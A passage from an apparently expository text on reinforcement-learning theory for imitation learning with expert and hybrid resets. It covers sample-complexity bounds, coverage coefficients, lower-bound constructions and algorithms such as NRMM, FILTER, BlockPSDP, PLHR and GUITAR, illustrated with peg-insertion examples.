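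Swamy and colleagues prove that the factor of H² in the performance bound can't be improved in general. Their example is a path along a cliff. The expert always takes action 1 and stays on the path. If the learner takes action 2 in the first state, it falls off the cliff and loses a point at every remaining step.

Suppose the learned policies are perfect except at the first step, where they take action 2 with probability εH. Only one of MMDP's H games then has any error, εH per time step, so the average over all H games is ε. But the learner loses about H points when it falls, which happens with probability εH, so the real gap is about εH². With H = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the learner falls in 1% of episodes and loses 1 point per episode on average.

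The example shows how a small average training error can hide a serious mistake. More rollouts would reduce the error, so MMDP need not make that mistake. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note that for their own algorithm, which has the same H²ε term, setting ε to 1/H makes the loss from imperfect search grow only linearly in H. That choice of ε multiplies the number of interactions by H², a factor the calculation above already includes.

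### What rollouts reveal in the three-row example

Behavioural cloning also has a worst-case gap of order εH², and it needs no interaction. Swamy and colleagues use a small grid to explain what the rollouts add. The grid has three rows, and at each time step the learner moves up one row, down one row or stays where it is. The expert always stays in the middle row. The true reward gives a point for each step in either of the top two rows.

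MMDP has already learned the policies for steps 2 to H and must now choose the first action. The policies for steps 3 onwards stay in their row, but the one for step 2 is flawed and moves down with probability εH. Cloning copies the expert by staying in the middle row, without accounting for this flaw. With probability εH, the next action drops the learner into the bottom row for the rest of the episode, which gives an expected loss of εH(H − 1). With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 9.9 points.

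The rollouts reveal the flaw before the learner chooses an action. Some start with a random move up and keep earning points even when the second action moves down, because the learner only falls back to the middle row. Moving up first therefore eliminates the loss. The learner chooses a different action from the expert's because the rollouts include its own later mistakes.

The example depends on which rewards are in F. In their general set-up, Swamy and colleagues assume that F contains the negative of every reward in it. MMDP's game would then include a reward that penalises time in the top two rows, and under that reward moving up would look worse than the expert's action. Copying the expert would again be the safest choice. The advantage over cloning is clearer when an algorithm fixes one reward before improving the policy, as the next one does.

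### One policy instead of H

MMDP stores a separate policy for every time step, which is awkward for long tasks. Swamy and colleagues did not implement it for their experiments because episodes could last 1,000 steps. Their second algorithm, NRMM (No-Regret Moment Matching), learns a single policy for the whole episode. Each round has four parts:

1. Choose a random time step and reset the learner to a state that the expert visited at that step.
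2. Take a random action, follow the current policy until the episode ends, and repeat until there are M rollouts.
3. Run complete episodes from the ordinary start, and pick the reward in F that best separates them from the demonstrations.
4. Score the new rollouts with that reward, add them to those from earlier rounds, and update the policy on the whole collection with a no-regret rule.

The policy update comes from No-Regret Policy Iteration (NRPI), which Ross and Bagnell (2014) introduced in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. PSDP fixes the policies for later time steps before it chooses an earlier one. NRPI uses the same policy to choose the current action and finish the episode, so every update changes the values on which it was based. Training on every batch collected so far keeps the policy from swinging back and forth in response to the latest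 one.

Ross and Bagnell's paper also presents AggreVaTe, a method that requires an expert who can be queried during training. It lets the learner act until a random moment, tries an action, and has the expert finish the episode. NRMM does the reverse, starting in the expert's states and letting the learner finish. Both can be understood through the performance difference lemma, which holds for any two policies and can therefore average over the states of either. NRMM needs only recordings of the expert, but unlike AggreVaTe, it must be able to reset the environment to the expert's states.

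The third part of an NRMM round uses complete episodes because they give a less noisy comparison than partial ones. If rewards at different time steps are independent and H = 100, Swamy and colleagues' formulas show that the comparison's variance is 200 times that of a single reward with complete episodes and 9,900 times with partial ones.

NRMM needs the same order of interactions per round as MMDP, log(|Π||F|/δ) × H³A²/ε², and the gap again has matching upper and lower bounds of order εH², where ε is now the policy's average regret. The number of rounds is less certain, because MMDP always stops after H, whereas NRMM has to continue until its average regret is small enough. For many problems, that average falls in proportion to 1/√N after N rounds. Ignoring constants, reaching ε = 0.1/H then takes 100H² rounds, or a million at H = 100. The total number of interactions is still polynomial,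 but with a higher power of H than MMDP's.

### Why the learner can ignore better policies

The versions of MMDP and NRMM described so far are primal, because the policy player follows the no-regret rule. Swamy and colleagues also give dual versions, which choose a reward with a no-regret rule, run a complete PSDP or NRPI search for that reward, and then choose the next one.

It isn't obvious that dual algorithms can use expert resets. A dual algorithm normally requires the best policy under each reward, but a search from expert states is only guaranteed to do about as well as policies that visit similar states to the expert. If the best policy under the current reward goes somewhere else, the search can miss it. Swamy and colleagues admit that in an earlier draft of their paper they wrongly concluded that dual algorithms could not use expert resets.

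The four-leaf tree shows that PSDP can match the expert without finding the best policy, a possibility they had overlooked. Suppose leaf 1, where the expert goes, is worth 1 point and leaf 3, in the other half of the tree, is worth 2. PSDP first resets to the expert's state just above leaf 1 and learns to go to that leaf. It then resets to the root and tries both directions. In the other half of the tree, the second action comes from a policy that has had no training there and may well turn towards the empty leaf 4. If it does, PSDP settles on leaf 1, matching the expert's score but missing the 2 points at leaf 3.

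Matching the expert in this way is enough, so the learner does not need to find the best policy under each round's reward. The convergence proof by Ren and colleagues, which applies to any policy search, bounds the final gap by the average policy shortfall plus H times the average reward regret, and the shortfall compares each round's policy only with the expert.

The shortfall is also a sum over rounds, so a good round can offset a bad one. If the learner falls short of the expert by 3 points, 1 point and 0 points in three rounds and beats it by 2 in a fourth, the average shortfall is 0.5. Ren and colleagues point out that this requirement is weaker than the one in Swamy and colleagues' proofs, where the learner has to compete with the expert in every round.

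PSDP and NRPI with expert resets meet even the stronger requirement, with a shortfall of at most εH² per round. Substituting this into the bound gives a total gap of at most εH² plus H times the average reward regret, which goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Each round needs polynomially many interactions, but the dual version of MMDP has to repeat its entire backward sweep for every new reward, and the dual version of NRMM needs repeated policy updates within each round.

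### FILTER mixes two kinds of start

Expert resets avoid the exponential search that ordinary starts can require, but they give little weight in training to a harmful first-step mistake. In the cliff example, only one NRMM rollout in H begins at the first state, so the average training error is ε. If every rollout began there, the policy's real loss would be the same but the training error would be εH, so the ratio of loss to training error would grow only linearly with the horizon.

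FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) starts each rollout in an expert state with probability α. Otherwise, the learner reaches its starting state by running its own policy from the ordinary start. Setting α = 1 gives NRMM, and α = 0 gives something close to standard primal IRL. Swamy and colleagues propose either keeping α at 0.5 or lowering it gradually from 1 to 0. Lowering it gradually is meant to let the learner first find a reasonable policy and then correct the mistakes that matter from the ordinary start. They tested FILTER on simulated control tasks.

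Their guarantee is that at least one of the policies FILTER produces satisfies

J(expert, r) − J(π, r) ≤ min( εH², ε_RL H )

where ε is the average regret on expert states and ε_RL is the average error from ordinary starts, per time step. If H = 100, ε = 0.0005 and ε_RL = 0.02, the two bounds are 5 and 2 points, and the smaller one applies.

The second bound is weaker than it looks because it follows directly from the definition of ε_RL H as the average, over all rounds, of the largest gap under any reward in F. The best policy is at least as good as the average one, and the gap under the true reward can't exceed the largest gap. Neither bound gives the number of interactions FILTER needs to make either error small.

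Swamy and colleagues could not prove such a result. FILTER trains on a mixture of starting states, and a policy can make up for losses on one part of the mixture with gains on the other, so good performance on the mixture doesn't easily translate into good performance on either part. The existing tools for relating the two give bounds too loose to be useful for flexible classes such as neural networks. In 2002, Kakade and Langford had suggested mixing ordinary starts into a restart distribution, also without formally analyzing the benefit. Swamy and colleagues suggest training two reward functions, one for each kind of start, and having the learner use the more pessimistic of the two.

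The version of FILTER in their experiments also departs from the theory by improving the policy in every state along a rollout, instead of only the state where the rollout began. This uses the data more fully, but they acknowledge that it could worsen the performance bounds by a factor of H.

### What the proofs take for granted

The polynomial bounds for MMDP and NRMM assume that the learner knows the expert's state distribution at every time step and can draw from it as often as it likes. Real demonstrations provide only a sample. With 25 recordings, the learner has 25 states to start from at step 100, and more interaction can't supply expert states that the recordings lack. The interaction bounds therefore don't show how many demonstrations a task needs. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues criticise the 2023 analysis for assuming infinite expert data and analyse the finite case for their own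 algorithm.

The resets also have to restore the full state. Two moments in the peg task can look identical on camera while the arm is moving at different speeds or pressing on the rim with different forces. If the reset restores the wrong speed or force, the rollout starts in a state the expert never visited, and the average in the algorithm no longer matches the one in the lemma.

Realisability guarantees that the policy class Π contains a policy at least as good as the expert at each step of the backward search. If the expert's policy is outside Π, the best available policy may do worse than the expert at every step, and extra rollouts can't remove that gap. Swamy and colleagues mention that similar bounds with an additional error term would hold in this case, but don't develop them.

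Finally, the true reward must belong to F, as in every guarantee based on the two-player game.

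## Reset states that differ from the expert's

A learner often has good starting states that did not come from the expert. An engineer could set the peg at various heights and angles around the hole, or reload states from the logs of an older controller. The proofs for expert resets don't cover these cases, because the performance difference lemma averages over the expert's states and the search must average over the same states.

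A very small mismatch does little harm. At H = 100, the penalty in the 2003 theorem for PSDP is 10 points out of 100 if the average distance between the two state distributions is 0.001, but at a distance of 0.01 the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The engineer's hand-placed states would be much further from the expert's than 0.01.

For broader collections of reset states, theorists instead ask whether the resets give every important state enough probability. Their theorems come from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner observes the true reward, has no demonstrations and tries to find a policy close to the best one in its class. Most of these theorems assume that an episode's total reward is at most 1.

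### Three coverage coefficients

A *coverage coefficient* is the largest factor by which a reset distribution under-represents a state. Let μ_h(x) be the probability that the resets for step h give to state x. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, compares three versions:

- *Policy-class concentrability* is the largest value of d_h(x)/μ_h(x), where d_h(x) is the probability that a policy visits x at step h. The maximum runs over all steps, all states and all policies in the class Π.
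- *All-policy concentrability* is the same ratio, with the maximum over every possible policy, including those outside Π.
- *Pushforward concentrability* is the largest value of P(x′ | x, a)/μ_{h+1}(x′), where P is the probability that action a in state x leads to x′. It covers every state and action, whether or not any policy gets there.

Suppose the peg is either aligned or tilted, and starts aligned with probability 0.8. The arm can move slowly or quickly. From the aligned state, a slow move leaves the peg tilted with probability 0.1 and a quick move with probability 0.4. From the tilted state, the probability that it stays tilted is 0.5 for a slow move and 0.9 for a quick one. Every policy in the class makes a slow first move. The resets for step 2 are 90% aligned and 10% tilted.

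| Coefficient | Highest chance of a tilted peg at step 2 | Divided by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-class | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 1.8 |
| All-policy | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 | 5 |
| Pushforward | 0.90, from a quick move in the tilted state | 9 |

The ratios for the aligned state are all at most 1, so the last column gives the three coefficients. If the resets were half aligned and half tilted, all three coefficients would be below 2.

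The coefficients always come in this order because Π is a subset of all policies, and because a policy's chance of reaching a state is an average of one-step transition probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

The pushforward version comes from research on learning from a fixed dataset. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, trace it to a 2003 paper and acknowledge that it is stricter than the more popular versions. The pushforward version restricts the environment as well as the resets. If a million states each lead to a different next state, some next state has a reset probability of at most one in a million. The coefficient is then at least a million, even if the policies in the class visit only a few states.

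### How gains in one state hide losses in another

Suppose that at some step the expert is always in state x, while the resets give probability ½ each to x and another state, y. The learner's action earns 0.4 less than the expert's would in x and 0.4 more in y. Its average loss is zero over the resets but 0.4 over the expert's states. The coverage coefficient is 2, but twice the average loss over the resets is still zero, which isn't a valid bound on the loss of 0.4.

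The problem is the negative loss in y. If no loss were negative, a loss of 0.4 in x would make the average over the resets at least 0.2. More generally, the average loss on the expert's states would then be at most C times the average over the resets, where C is the coverage coefficient.

The standard proof, which Li's 2025 thesis sets out in full, removes the negative losses by comparing the learner with the best action in each state instead of the expert's action. "Best" here means best given that the learner's own policies choose all later actions. Nothing can beat that action, so no loss is negative, and the gap to the expert is at most the sum of these larger losses:

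J(expert, r) − J(learner, r) ≤ Σ over h of (average loss on expert states) ≤ C × Σ over h of (average loss on resets)

The search now needs a single policy that comes close to the best action across all the reset states. The policy that takes the best action everywhere is the greedy improvement of the learner's later policies, and policy completeness guarantees that the class contains it. If the search comes within ε of this policy on average at every step, the total gap is at most HCε. The number of rollouts grows with 1/ε², so keeping the same total gap when C is 6 takes 36 times as many rollouts, which is still modest compared with exponential growth.

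If the policy class isn't complete, the bound has an extra term equal to C times the sum, over all steps, of how far the best policy in the class falls short of the greedy policy on the reset states. More rollouts can't shrink this term directly.

The proof uses the coverage ratio only for the policy that the learner competes with. An imitator with a complete class therefore only needs resets that cover the expert's states. A collection with half its weight on expert states has a ratio of at most 2 for the expert, whatever the other half contains.

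Completeness is hard to defend, though. Li's blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls the equivalent condition for value functions strange, because adding a single function to the class can break it. A larger policy network can likewise lose completeness that a smaller one had, since the class must also contain the greedy improvement of each new policy.

### PSDP fails in two steps

It would be convenient if containing an optimal policy, a weaker condition than completeness, were enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show with a two-step example that for PSDP it is not. Here is a version with the same values as theirs, where γ is a tiny positive number:

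| Step | State | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Go to High | Go to Low |
| 1 | Unreachable | Go to Trap | Go to High |
| 2 | High | Earn 1 + γ | Earn 1 |
| 2 | Low | Earn γ | Earn 0 |
| 2 | Trap | Earn 1 + γ | Earn 0 |

Every real episode begins in Start. No policy can get to Unreachable, but the resets for step 1 choose it with probability ¾ and Start with probability ¼. The resets for step 2 choose High or Low with probability ½ each. Each policy in the class fixes one action for each step and takes it whatever the state. The policy-class coefficient is 4, because every episode visits Start and the resets choose it with probability only ¼. Taking action 0 twice is optimal and earns 1 + γ.

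PSDP learns the last step first:

1. At step 2, action 0 averages ½ + γ over the resets and action 1 averages ½. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/γ² rollouts. With fewer, PSDP has a substantial chance of choosing action 1.
2. At step 1, if action 1 follows, action 0 averages ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0 = ¼ and action 1 averages ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. PSDP chooses action 1.
3. From the real start, the learned policy goes to Low and earns nothing, a loss of 1 + γ.

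The mistake at step 2 loses only γ in High and Low, but 1 + γ in Trap, where no reset begins. That makes action 0 look bad from Unreachable, which has three times the weight of Start. The greedy policy at step 1 would take action 0 in Start and action 1 in Unreachable, and would average 1. That policy isn't in the class, whose best policy averages ¾. Multiplying the shortfall of ¼ by the coefficient of 4 gives 1, which is the actual loss apart from γ.

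Krishnamurthy and colleagues concede that resets to an unreachable state are somewhat unnatural, so they also analysed resets that a mixture of policies in the class could produce. With these resets, PSDP eventually finds a good policy, but in the worst case the number of samples it needs is the coverage coefficient raised to a power proportional to H. Conservative Policy Iteration, the algorithm from Kakade and Langford's 2002 paper, also fails on these worst-case examples. It can stop at its initial policy because no other policy in the class looks much better on the resets.

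These are weaknesses of particular algorithms. Both examples have so few states that a standard method for small environments solves them from the ordinary start. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* adds that a trivial algorithm that learns the best first action avoids the lower bound for PSDP.

### Classes without an optimal policy

If the class lacks an optimal policy, the problem is not limited to PSDP. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove this using another combination lock with rich observations. Besides the good and bad situations, this lock has *distractors*, which no policy can reach from the start. A distractor behaves like a good situation until the last action. In a good situation, the correct last digit earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, but in a distractor these rewards are swapped. In a bad situation, the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

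One quarter of the resets are to good situations, one quarter to distractors and half to bad situations. If the learner enters all the remaining digits correctly, it earns 1 from good situations, 0 from distractors and ½ on average from bad ones, so its overall average is ½. If only the last digit is wrong, the rewards for good situations and distractors swap, and the average is still ½. Any earlier mistake leads to a bad situation, where a coin flip decides the reward. Every fixed sequence of actions from the resets therefore gives the same distribution of rewards, and the learner must still guess the code from the ordinary start.

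The theorem gives a lower bound of 2^Ω(H) samples for guaranteeing a policy within 1/16 of the best in the class, even when the policy-class coefficient is 6 (the construction's is at most 4). It applies to the same kind of algorithm as the lower bound for generative models. The class consists of fixed action sequences, whereas an optimal policy would have to choose its last action according to the hidden situation. The proof depends on the class not containing an optimal policy.

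### Classes with an optimal policy

The case in between, where the class contains an optimal policy but is not complete, remained open until August 2026. Li then settled it, obtaining the results with GPT 5.6 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, and with assistance from Charlie Hou and Xuchen You. Combined with the older theorems, they give the following growth in the number of samples when the coverage coefficient and the number of actions are constant:

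| What the class contains | Policy-class or all-policy coverage | Pushforward coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy improvement of each of its policies | Polynomial in H | Polynomial in H |
| An optimal policy | Exponential in H | Exponential in √H |
| Neither | Exponential in H | Exponential in H |

For the middle entry in the first column, Li builds a lock with four hidden situations: good, bad, verifier and neutral. The reward at the end of the episode is 1 in verifier, ½ in good or neutral, and 0 in bad. In the first half of the episode, a wrong digit changes good to bad and verifier to neutral. In the second half, good and neutral are safe whatever the learner does, but a wrong digit changes verifier to bad. A real episode starts in good, so its reward is ½ if the first H/2 digits are right and 0 otherwise.

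A learner working backwards would try to find the last digit of the first half by testing both values from reset states, a quarter of which are in each situation:

- With the right digit, good goes on to earn ½. Verifier enters the second half, where one wrong digit sends it to bad and it earns 0.
- With the wrong digit, good becomes bad and earns 0, while verifier becomes neutral and earns ½.

Either way, half of the rollouts earn ½ and the other half earn nothing. The learner can tell which digit is right only if it also enters the rest of the code correctly. It can't learn the rest of the code from resets in the second half, because these place it only in good or bad states, where the remaining actions make no difference.

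The all-policy coefficient is at most 4 because no policy can reach a verifier situation from the ordinary start and the later resets can omit these situations. Li proves that guaranteeing a policy within 1/8 of the best still takes 2^Ω(H) samples. Pushforward coverage rules out this lock because each verifier situation leads to another at the next step, so resets that omit them have an infinite pushforward coefficient.

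### BlockPSDP

With pushforward coverage, an algorithm called BlockPSDP reduces the growth to an exponential in √H. It divides the H steps into K blocks of L steps and learns a whole block at a time, starting with the last:

1. Draw a state from the resets for the block's first step.
2. Take random actions until the block ends, then follow the policies already learned for later blocks.
3. Repeat this n times. For each candidate policy, add up the rewards of the rollouts whose actions agree with it throughout the block, and choose the candidate with the highest total.

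Long blocks are expensive because only about one rollout in A^L agrees with any given candidate. Short blocks are expensive because errors grow at the boundaries between them. Let e_k be the average shortfall from an optimal policy when rollouts start at block k, and let η be the search error within one block. Li shows that

e_k ≤ η + C × e_{k+1}

where C is the pushforward coefficient. An optimal policy is at least as good as the learner's in every state, so the shortfall is never negative and the proof can move from one state distribution to another at the cost of a factor of C. This replaces the argument from completeness, but the factor now applies again at every boundary. With C = 2 and ten blocks, an error in the last block can be 512 times larger by the first.

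To compensate, each block's search must be more accurate by a factor of about C^(K−1), which multiplies the number of rollouts by the square of that. The main factor in the number of rollouts per block is therefore A^L × C^(2(K−1)). For H = 100, with A = 2 and C = 2:

| Block length L | Number of blocks K | A^L × C^(2(K−1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 × 10⁵⁹ |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

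Blocks of one step give ordinary PSDP, and a single block of 100 steps means acting at random for the whole episode. Since L × K = H, making one exponent smaller makes the other larger, and the total is lowest when both are of order √H. The exact optimum depends on C. With C = 8, using blocks of 25 steps instead of 10 reduces the main factor from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁴³. In Li's bound, which uses blocks of length √H, raising H from 100 to 400 squares the exponential factor, whereas a factor exponential in H would be raised to the fourth power.

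No algorithm can always avoid exponential growth in √H. Li constructs a lock whose code has √H digits and repeats in each of √H blocks, with a pushforward coefficient of at most 8. Decoy situations cancel the evidence from the resets unless the learner enters the correct digits for the rest of the current block and all of the next one. The last block has no next block, but there the correct digit raises the chance of a reward by only 4^(−√H)/8. The learner therefore has to guess the code or detect that difference. At H = 100, the code has ten binary digits and so only 1,024 possible values, which means this lower bound is not an obstacle for tasks of that length.

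Using a class of value functions would avoid the problem. Xie and Jiang prove that, with pushforward coverage, a polynomial amount of data is enough if the class contains the optimal value function. They study a discounted task without a fixed horizon, and their data consist of single transitions, which a learner with resets could collect by taking one random action from each reset state. However, their algorithm compares every pair of functions in the class, which takes far too much computation when the class is large.

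### Resets combined with a local simulator

The distractor lock works only because the learner can't return to an observation. With a local simulator, it could reload an observation from the last step and try both actions several times. A good situation gives a reward for one action, a distractor gives it for the other, and a bad situation gives it at random for both. The learner could then tell which observations behave alike and work backwards from the last step.

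Krishnamurthy and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called PLHR (Policy Learning for Hybrid Resets). It applies to *Block MDPs*, environments with a limited number of hidden situations and any number of observations, where each observation belongs to exactly one situation. All the locks with rich observations are Block MDPs.

PLHR builds a *policy emulator*, a small artificial environment in which every policy in the class has nearly the same value as in the real one. The emulator doesn't have to reproduce what the observations look like or how likely each one is. PLHR constructs it as follows:

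1. Draw a polynomial number of observations from the resets for each step. These are the emulator's states.
2. Return to each observation repeatedly and estimate the reward for each action.
3. Starting from the last step, take each action from each stored observation and record which new observations follow. Match these to stored observations from which the same policies earn similar rewards.
4. Check the emulator's predictions against real rollouts. If a prediction is wrong, find the faulty transition, correct it and resume from that step.

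PLHR keeps one *test policy* for each pair of stored observations, because trying every policy from every new observation would take too many rollouts. The test policy is the one for which the emulator predicts the largest difference in value between the two observations. The check in the fourth part of the procedure keeps these test policies accurate. Without it, the error in the emulator's values could double at every step back towards the start.

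Once the emulator is complete, PLHR returns the policy with the highest value in it. Completeness isn't necessary, and the class doesn't even need to contain an optimal policy. With S hidden situations and pushforward coefficient C, the number of samples is at most of order

C⁴ S²⁴ A³⁰ H³⁹ / ε¹⁸

times logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, but H³⁹ alone is larger than 2^H until H reaches about 325. The theorem establishes that hybrid resets can avoid exponential growth, and nobody should read it as a practical recipe. In a simpler setting, where the hidden transitions are deterministic and the learner can request an observation from any hidden situation, the bound falls to S⁵A²H⁵/ε². Both bounds count samples only, and PLHR also has to search the whole policy class for its test policies, which could take a great deal of computation.

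Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that small emulators exist in a wider range of environments, but they don't know how to build them from few samples. A physics simulator that can save and reload its state, combined with the engineer's collection of starting positions, would provide hybrid resets for the peg task.

### What the theorems imply for imitation

Unlike the learners in these theorems, an imitator has demonstrations. In both of Li's locks, an optimal policy is a fixed sequence of actions, so behavioural cloning could copy the whole sequence from one demonstration, as it does in the tree. The lower bounds apply to resets without demonstrations, and leave open how much a learner could achieve with both imperfect resets and the expert's actions.

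They are more relevant to an IRL algorithm that uses demonstrations only to choose rewards and takes its reset states from elsewhere, because in each round its policy search has to solve much the same problem.

Access to the expert also helps less when the expert's policy lies outside the learner's policy class. Li's thesis proves that even a learner that can query the expert's value for each action may then need a number of samples at least proportional to the spanning capacity. For such experts, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add other offline data to the resets.

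## Experts that the learner cannot copy

The guarantees for expert resets assume a realisable expert, but the expert's policy often lies outside the learner's policy class.

### Missing senses and different bodies

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give several reasons why a learner may be unable to copy an expert. One is that the expert may see more than the learner. For example, a human driver at a junction recognises hand gestures that an autonomous car may miss. Engineers who train walking robots often use a simulated expert that is given information the real robot can't measure, such as the exact friction of the ground.

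The expert may also have a different body from the learner's. A humanoid robot doesn't have a person's proportions or joints, so it can't reproduce every human motion. If the limbs differ in length, even a simulator can't put the learner in the expert's exact state, because the learner's body has no such pose. Some movements are also too demanding for the learner. A robot that can't jump high enough to dunk a basketball has to learn a layup from demonstrations of dunking.

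A learner that cannot copy the expert exactly will make some mistakes, and it needs interaction to find out which of them are serious. Behavioural cloning fits the expert's actions as closely as it can, but it can't distinguish harmless deviations from disastrous ones.

### Two ways expert resets go wrong

Expert resets can place the learner in a state that it will never reach by itself. In an example from Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, a humanoid learns to complete a backflip from the halfway point but can't reach that point. Conversely, the learner may reach a state but be unable to continue from it as the expert would. For example, a robot may run as fast as the expert but can't avoid obstacles at that speed.

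Practising in unreachable states can do harm as well as waste time. Suppose the technician bends the wrist of the peg arm sharply and brings the peg in from above. The learner's wrist doesn't bend that far, so it always comes in from the side. Its policy class also allows only one kind of final push, hard or soft, whatever the approach. The rewards are:

| Approach | Hard push | Soft push |
|---|---|---|
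| From above | 10 | 9 |
| From the side | 0 | 8 |

Every reset to an expert state near the hole starts from above, so the learner chooses the hard push. In real episodes the learner arrives from the side, where the hard push jams the peg and earns nothing, whereas a soft push would have earned 8.

### A lower bound that expert queries do not remove

Without further assumptions, every algorithm has at least one misspecified task in which it cannot avoid exponential growth. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues take this result from Jia and colleagues, whose theorem holds even when the learner has much more help than an imitator usually gets. The learner knows the true reward, can query a generative model, and can ask for the *expert value* of any action in any state, which is the total reward that would follow if the expert took over after that action.

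When the expert is outside a class of C policies, any algorithm can need on the order of C generative-model queries or on the order of C expert queries to come within 1/4 of the best policy in the class. This lower bound holds for every horizon H and every C up to 2^H, for some choice of policy class, expert and family of environments with two actions per step. At H = 30, C can be about a billion.

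Trying every policy in the class for a few episodes each also takes on the order of C episodes, so in these environments a learner that makes few expert queries can't do much better than brute force. If the class has only a few hundred policies, that many episodes is manageable.

The peg task suggests why expert values can be uninformative. A technician with a sense of touch might be able to insert the peg from any angle, so every angle has the same expert value. A learner without touch may succeed from only one angle, and the expert values don't show which one.

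The lower bound still holds if the expert answers with actions instead of values. Demonstrations are weaker still, because a learner that could make both kinds of query could record its own demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe the theorem as a limit on computational efficiency, but it bounds the number of queries, so it belongs here with the limits on interaction.

### STILE needs few demonstrations and an impractical amount of computation

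The number of demonstrations is a separate matter. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that it can stay modest under misspecification, using an algorithm called STILE (Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning). STILE assumes that the learner knows the environment's dynamics exactly and can therefore calculate how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. That amounts to an unlimited supply of free generative-model queries, which is why the lower bound doesn't apply. The algorithm has three steps:

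1. For every pair of policies in the class, find the bounded scoring function that best tells their behaviour apart.
2. For each policy, calculate its average score under every one of these functions, compare it with the average score of the demonstrations, and note the largest difference.
3. Return the policy whose largest difference is smallest.

The analysis uses a discounted task, in which rewards shrink by a factor γ at each step and 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between expert and learner is at most

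3D/(1 − γ), plus a term of order √(ln(|Π|/δ)/N)/(1 − γ)

where N is the number of recorded state-action pairs. D is the distance between the expert's behaviour and that of the closest policy in the class, on a scale from 0 for identical to 2 for no overlap. If γ = 0.99 and D = 0.02, the first term is 6 points out of a possible 100, and extra demonstrations don't reduce it.

The second term does shrink with more data, and it grows very slowly with the size of the class. Ignoring constants, with δ = 0.01 and a million policies, about 184,000 recorded pairs bring it down to 1 point. With a trillion policies, it takes only about 322,000 pairs.

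The computation grows much faster. A thousand policies make about half a million pairs, and a million policies make about 5 × 10¹¹. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out classes such as deep neural networks.

### The policy completeness error

A practical algorithm needs another assumption in place of realisability. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose *reward-agnostic policy completeness*, a relaxed form of policy completeness that allows some error but must hold for every candidate reward.

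Take one policy π from the class and one reward f. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward under f if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows π. The completeness error for this pair is

ε(π, f) = E[ max over a of Q(s, a) ] − max over π′ in Π of E[ Q(s, π′(s)) ]

where s is a random state from the expert's distribution. The first part chooses the best action separately in every state. The second has to use a single policy from the class for all of them. The overall error, ε_Π, is the largest value of ε(π, f) over all policies in Π and all rewards in F. It can be anywhere from 0 to H. The original definition uses advantages, which are values minus the value of the current policy, but the subtracted part cancels.

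Suppose that the peg touches the rim in 2% of the expert's states. In half of these it is aligned and in half it is tilted, and the learner, having no touch sensor, can't tell which. It can push or wiggle. Everywhere else, its class contains the best action. For one current policy, the values of Q under two candidate rewards are:

| Peg at the rim | Seating: push | Seating: wiggle | Gentleness: push | Gentleness: wiggle |
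|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Tilted | 4 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Under the seating reward, the best action in each state averages (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5. A learner that must take the same action in both states averages 7 by pushing or 8.5 by wiggling, so its better choice loses 1 point. Since this happens in 2% of states, ε(π, f) is 0.02. Under the gentleness reward, the best actions average 9 and either fixed choice averages 7, so the learner loses 2 points and the error is 0.04. If no other pair of policy and reward is worse, ε_Π is 0.04.

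So the completeness error can be small even when the expert is outside the class. It can also be large for a class that contains the expert, although the earlier bounds for expert resets apply to that class without a completeness term. This is because the definition of completeness error compares the learner with the best action in each state, while the performance difference lemma requires only a comparison with the expert's action.

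*Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, an early draft of the work by Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, justifies the stricter comparison on the grounds that the rewards chosen partway through training may be far from the true one, so the expert may not be optimal under them. The stricter comparison also keeps gains in one state from hiding losses in another when the resets include states outside the demonstrations. The paper presents completeness as a sufficient condition but does not show that it is necessary.

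### What GUITAR guarantees

GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets) is a dual algorithm much like the dual version of MMDP. In each round, it updates the reward with a no-regret rule called online mirror descent and then runs PSDP from a chosen reset distribution. When the resets are the expert's states and demonstrations are unlimited, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that

J(expert, r) − J(learner, r) ≤ Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|F|/n)

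Here the learner picks one of the policies from the n rounds at random for each episode, and ε is the accuracy of PSDP's search.

As in the proof for realisable experts, the reward player's regret gives the last term, and the performance difference lemma splits each round's gap into H comparisons on expert states. In each comparison, the expert's action is no better than the best action. The best policy in the class is worse than the best action by ε_Π on average, and the policy that PSDP finds is worse than the best policy in the class by at most Hε. Summing these differences over the H steps gives the other two terms.

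With H = 100 and the peg example's ε_Π of 0.04, the first term is 4 points. A search accuracy of ε = 0.0001 makes the second term 1 point. With 1,000 candidate rewards, about 69,000 rounds make the third term 1 point, for a total of 6 points.

More rollouts in each search reduce the second term. More rounds reduce the third, though each round needs its own backward sweep and therefore more interactions. Neither affects the first term, which depends only on the environment, the policy class and the reward class, so the guarantee never falls below 4 points however long the learner trains.

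Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe the misspecification error as linear in the horizon, whereas the error of behavioural cloning can grow quadratically. The linear growth holds if ε_Π stays constant as the task gets longer. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so no gap can exceed H, and the bound is useful only if ε_Π is well below 1. ε_Π may also grow with the horizon. If the wrong action at the rim jams the peg for the rest of the episode, the learner loses more reward in a longer episode.

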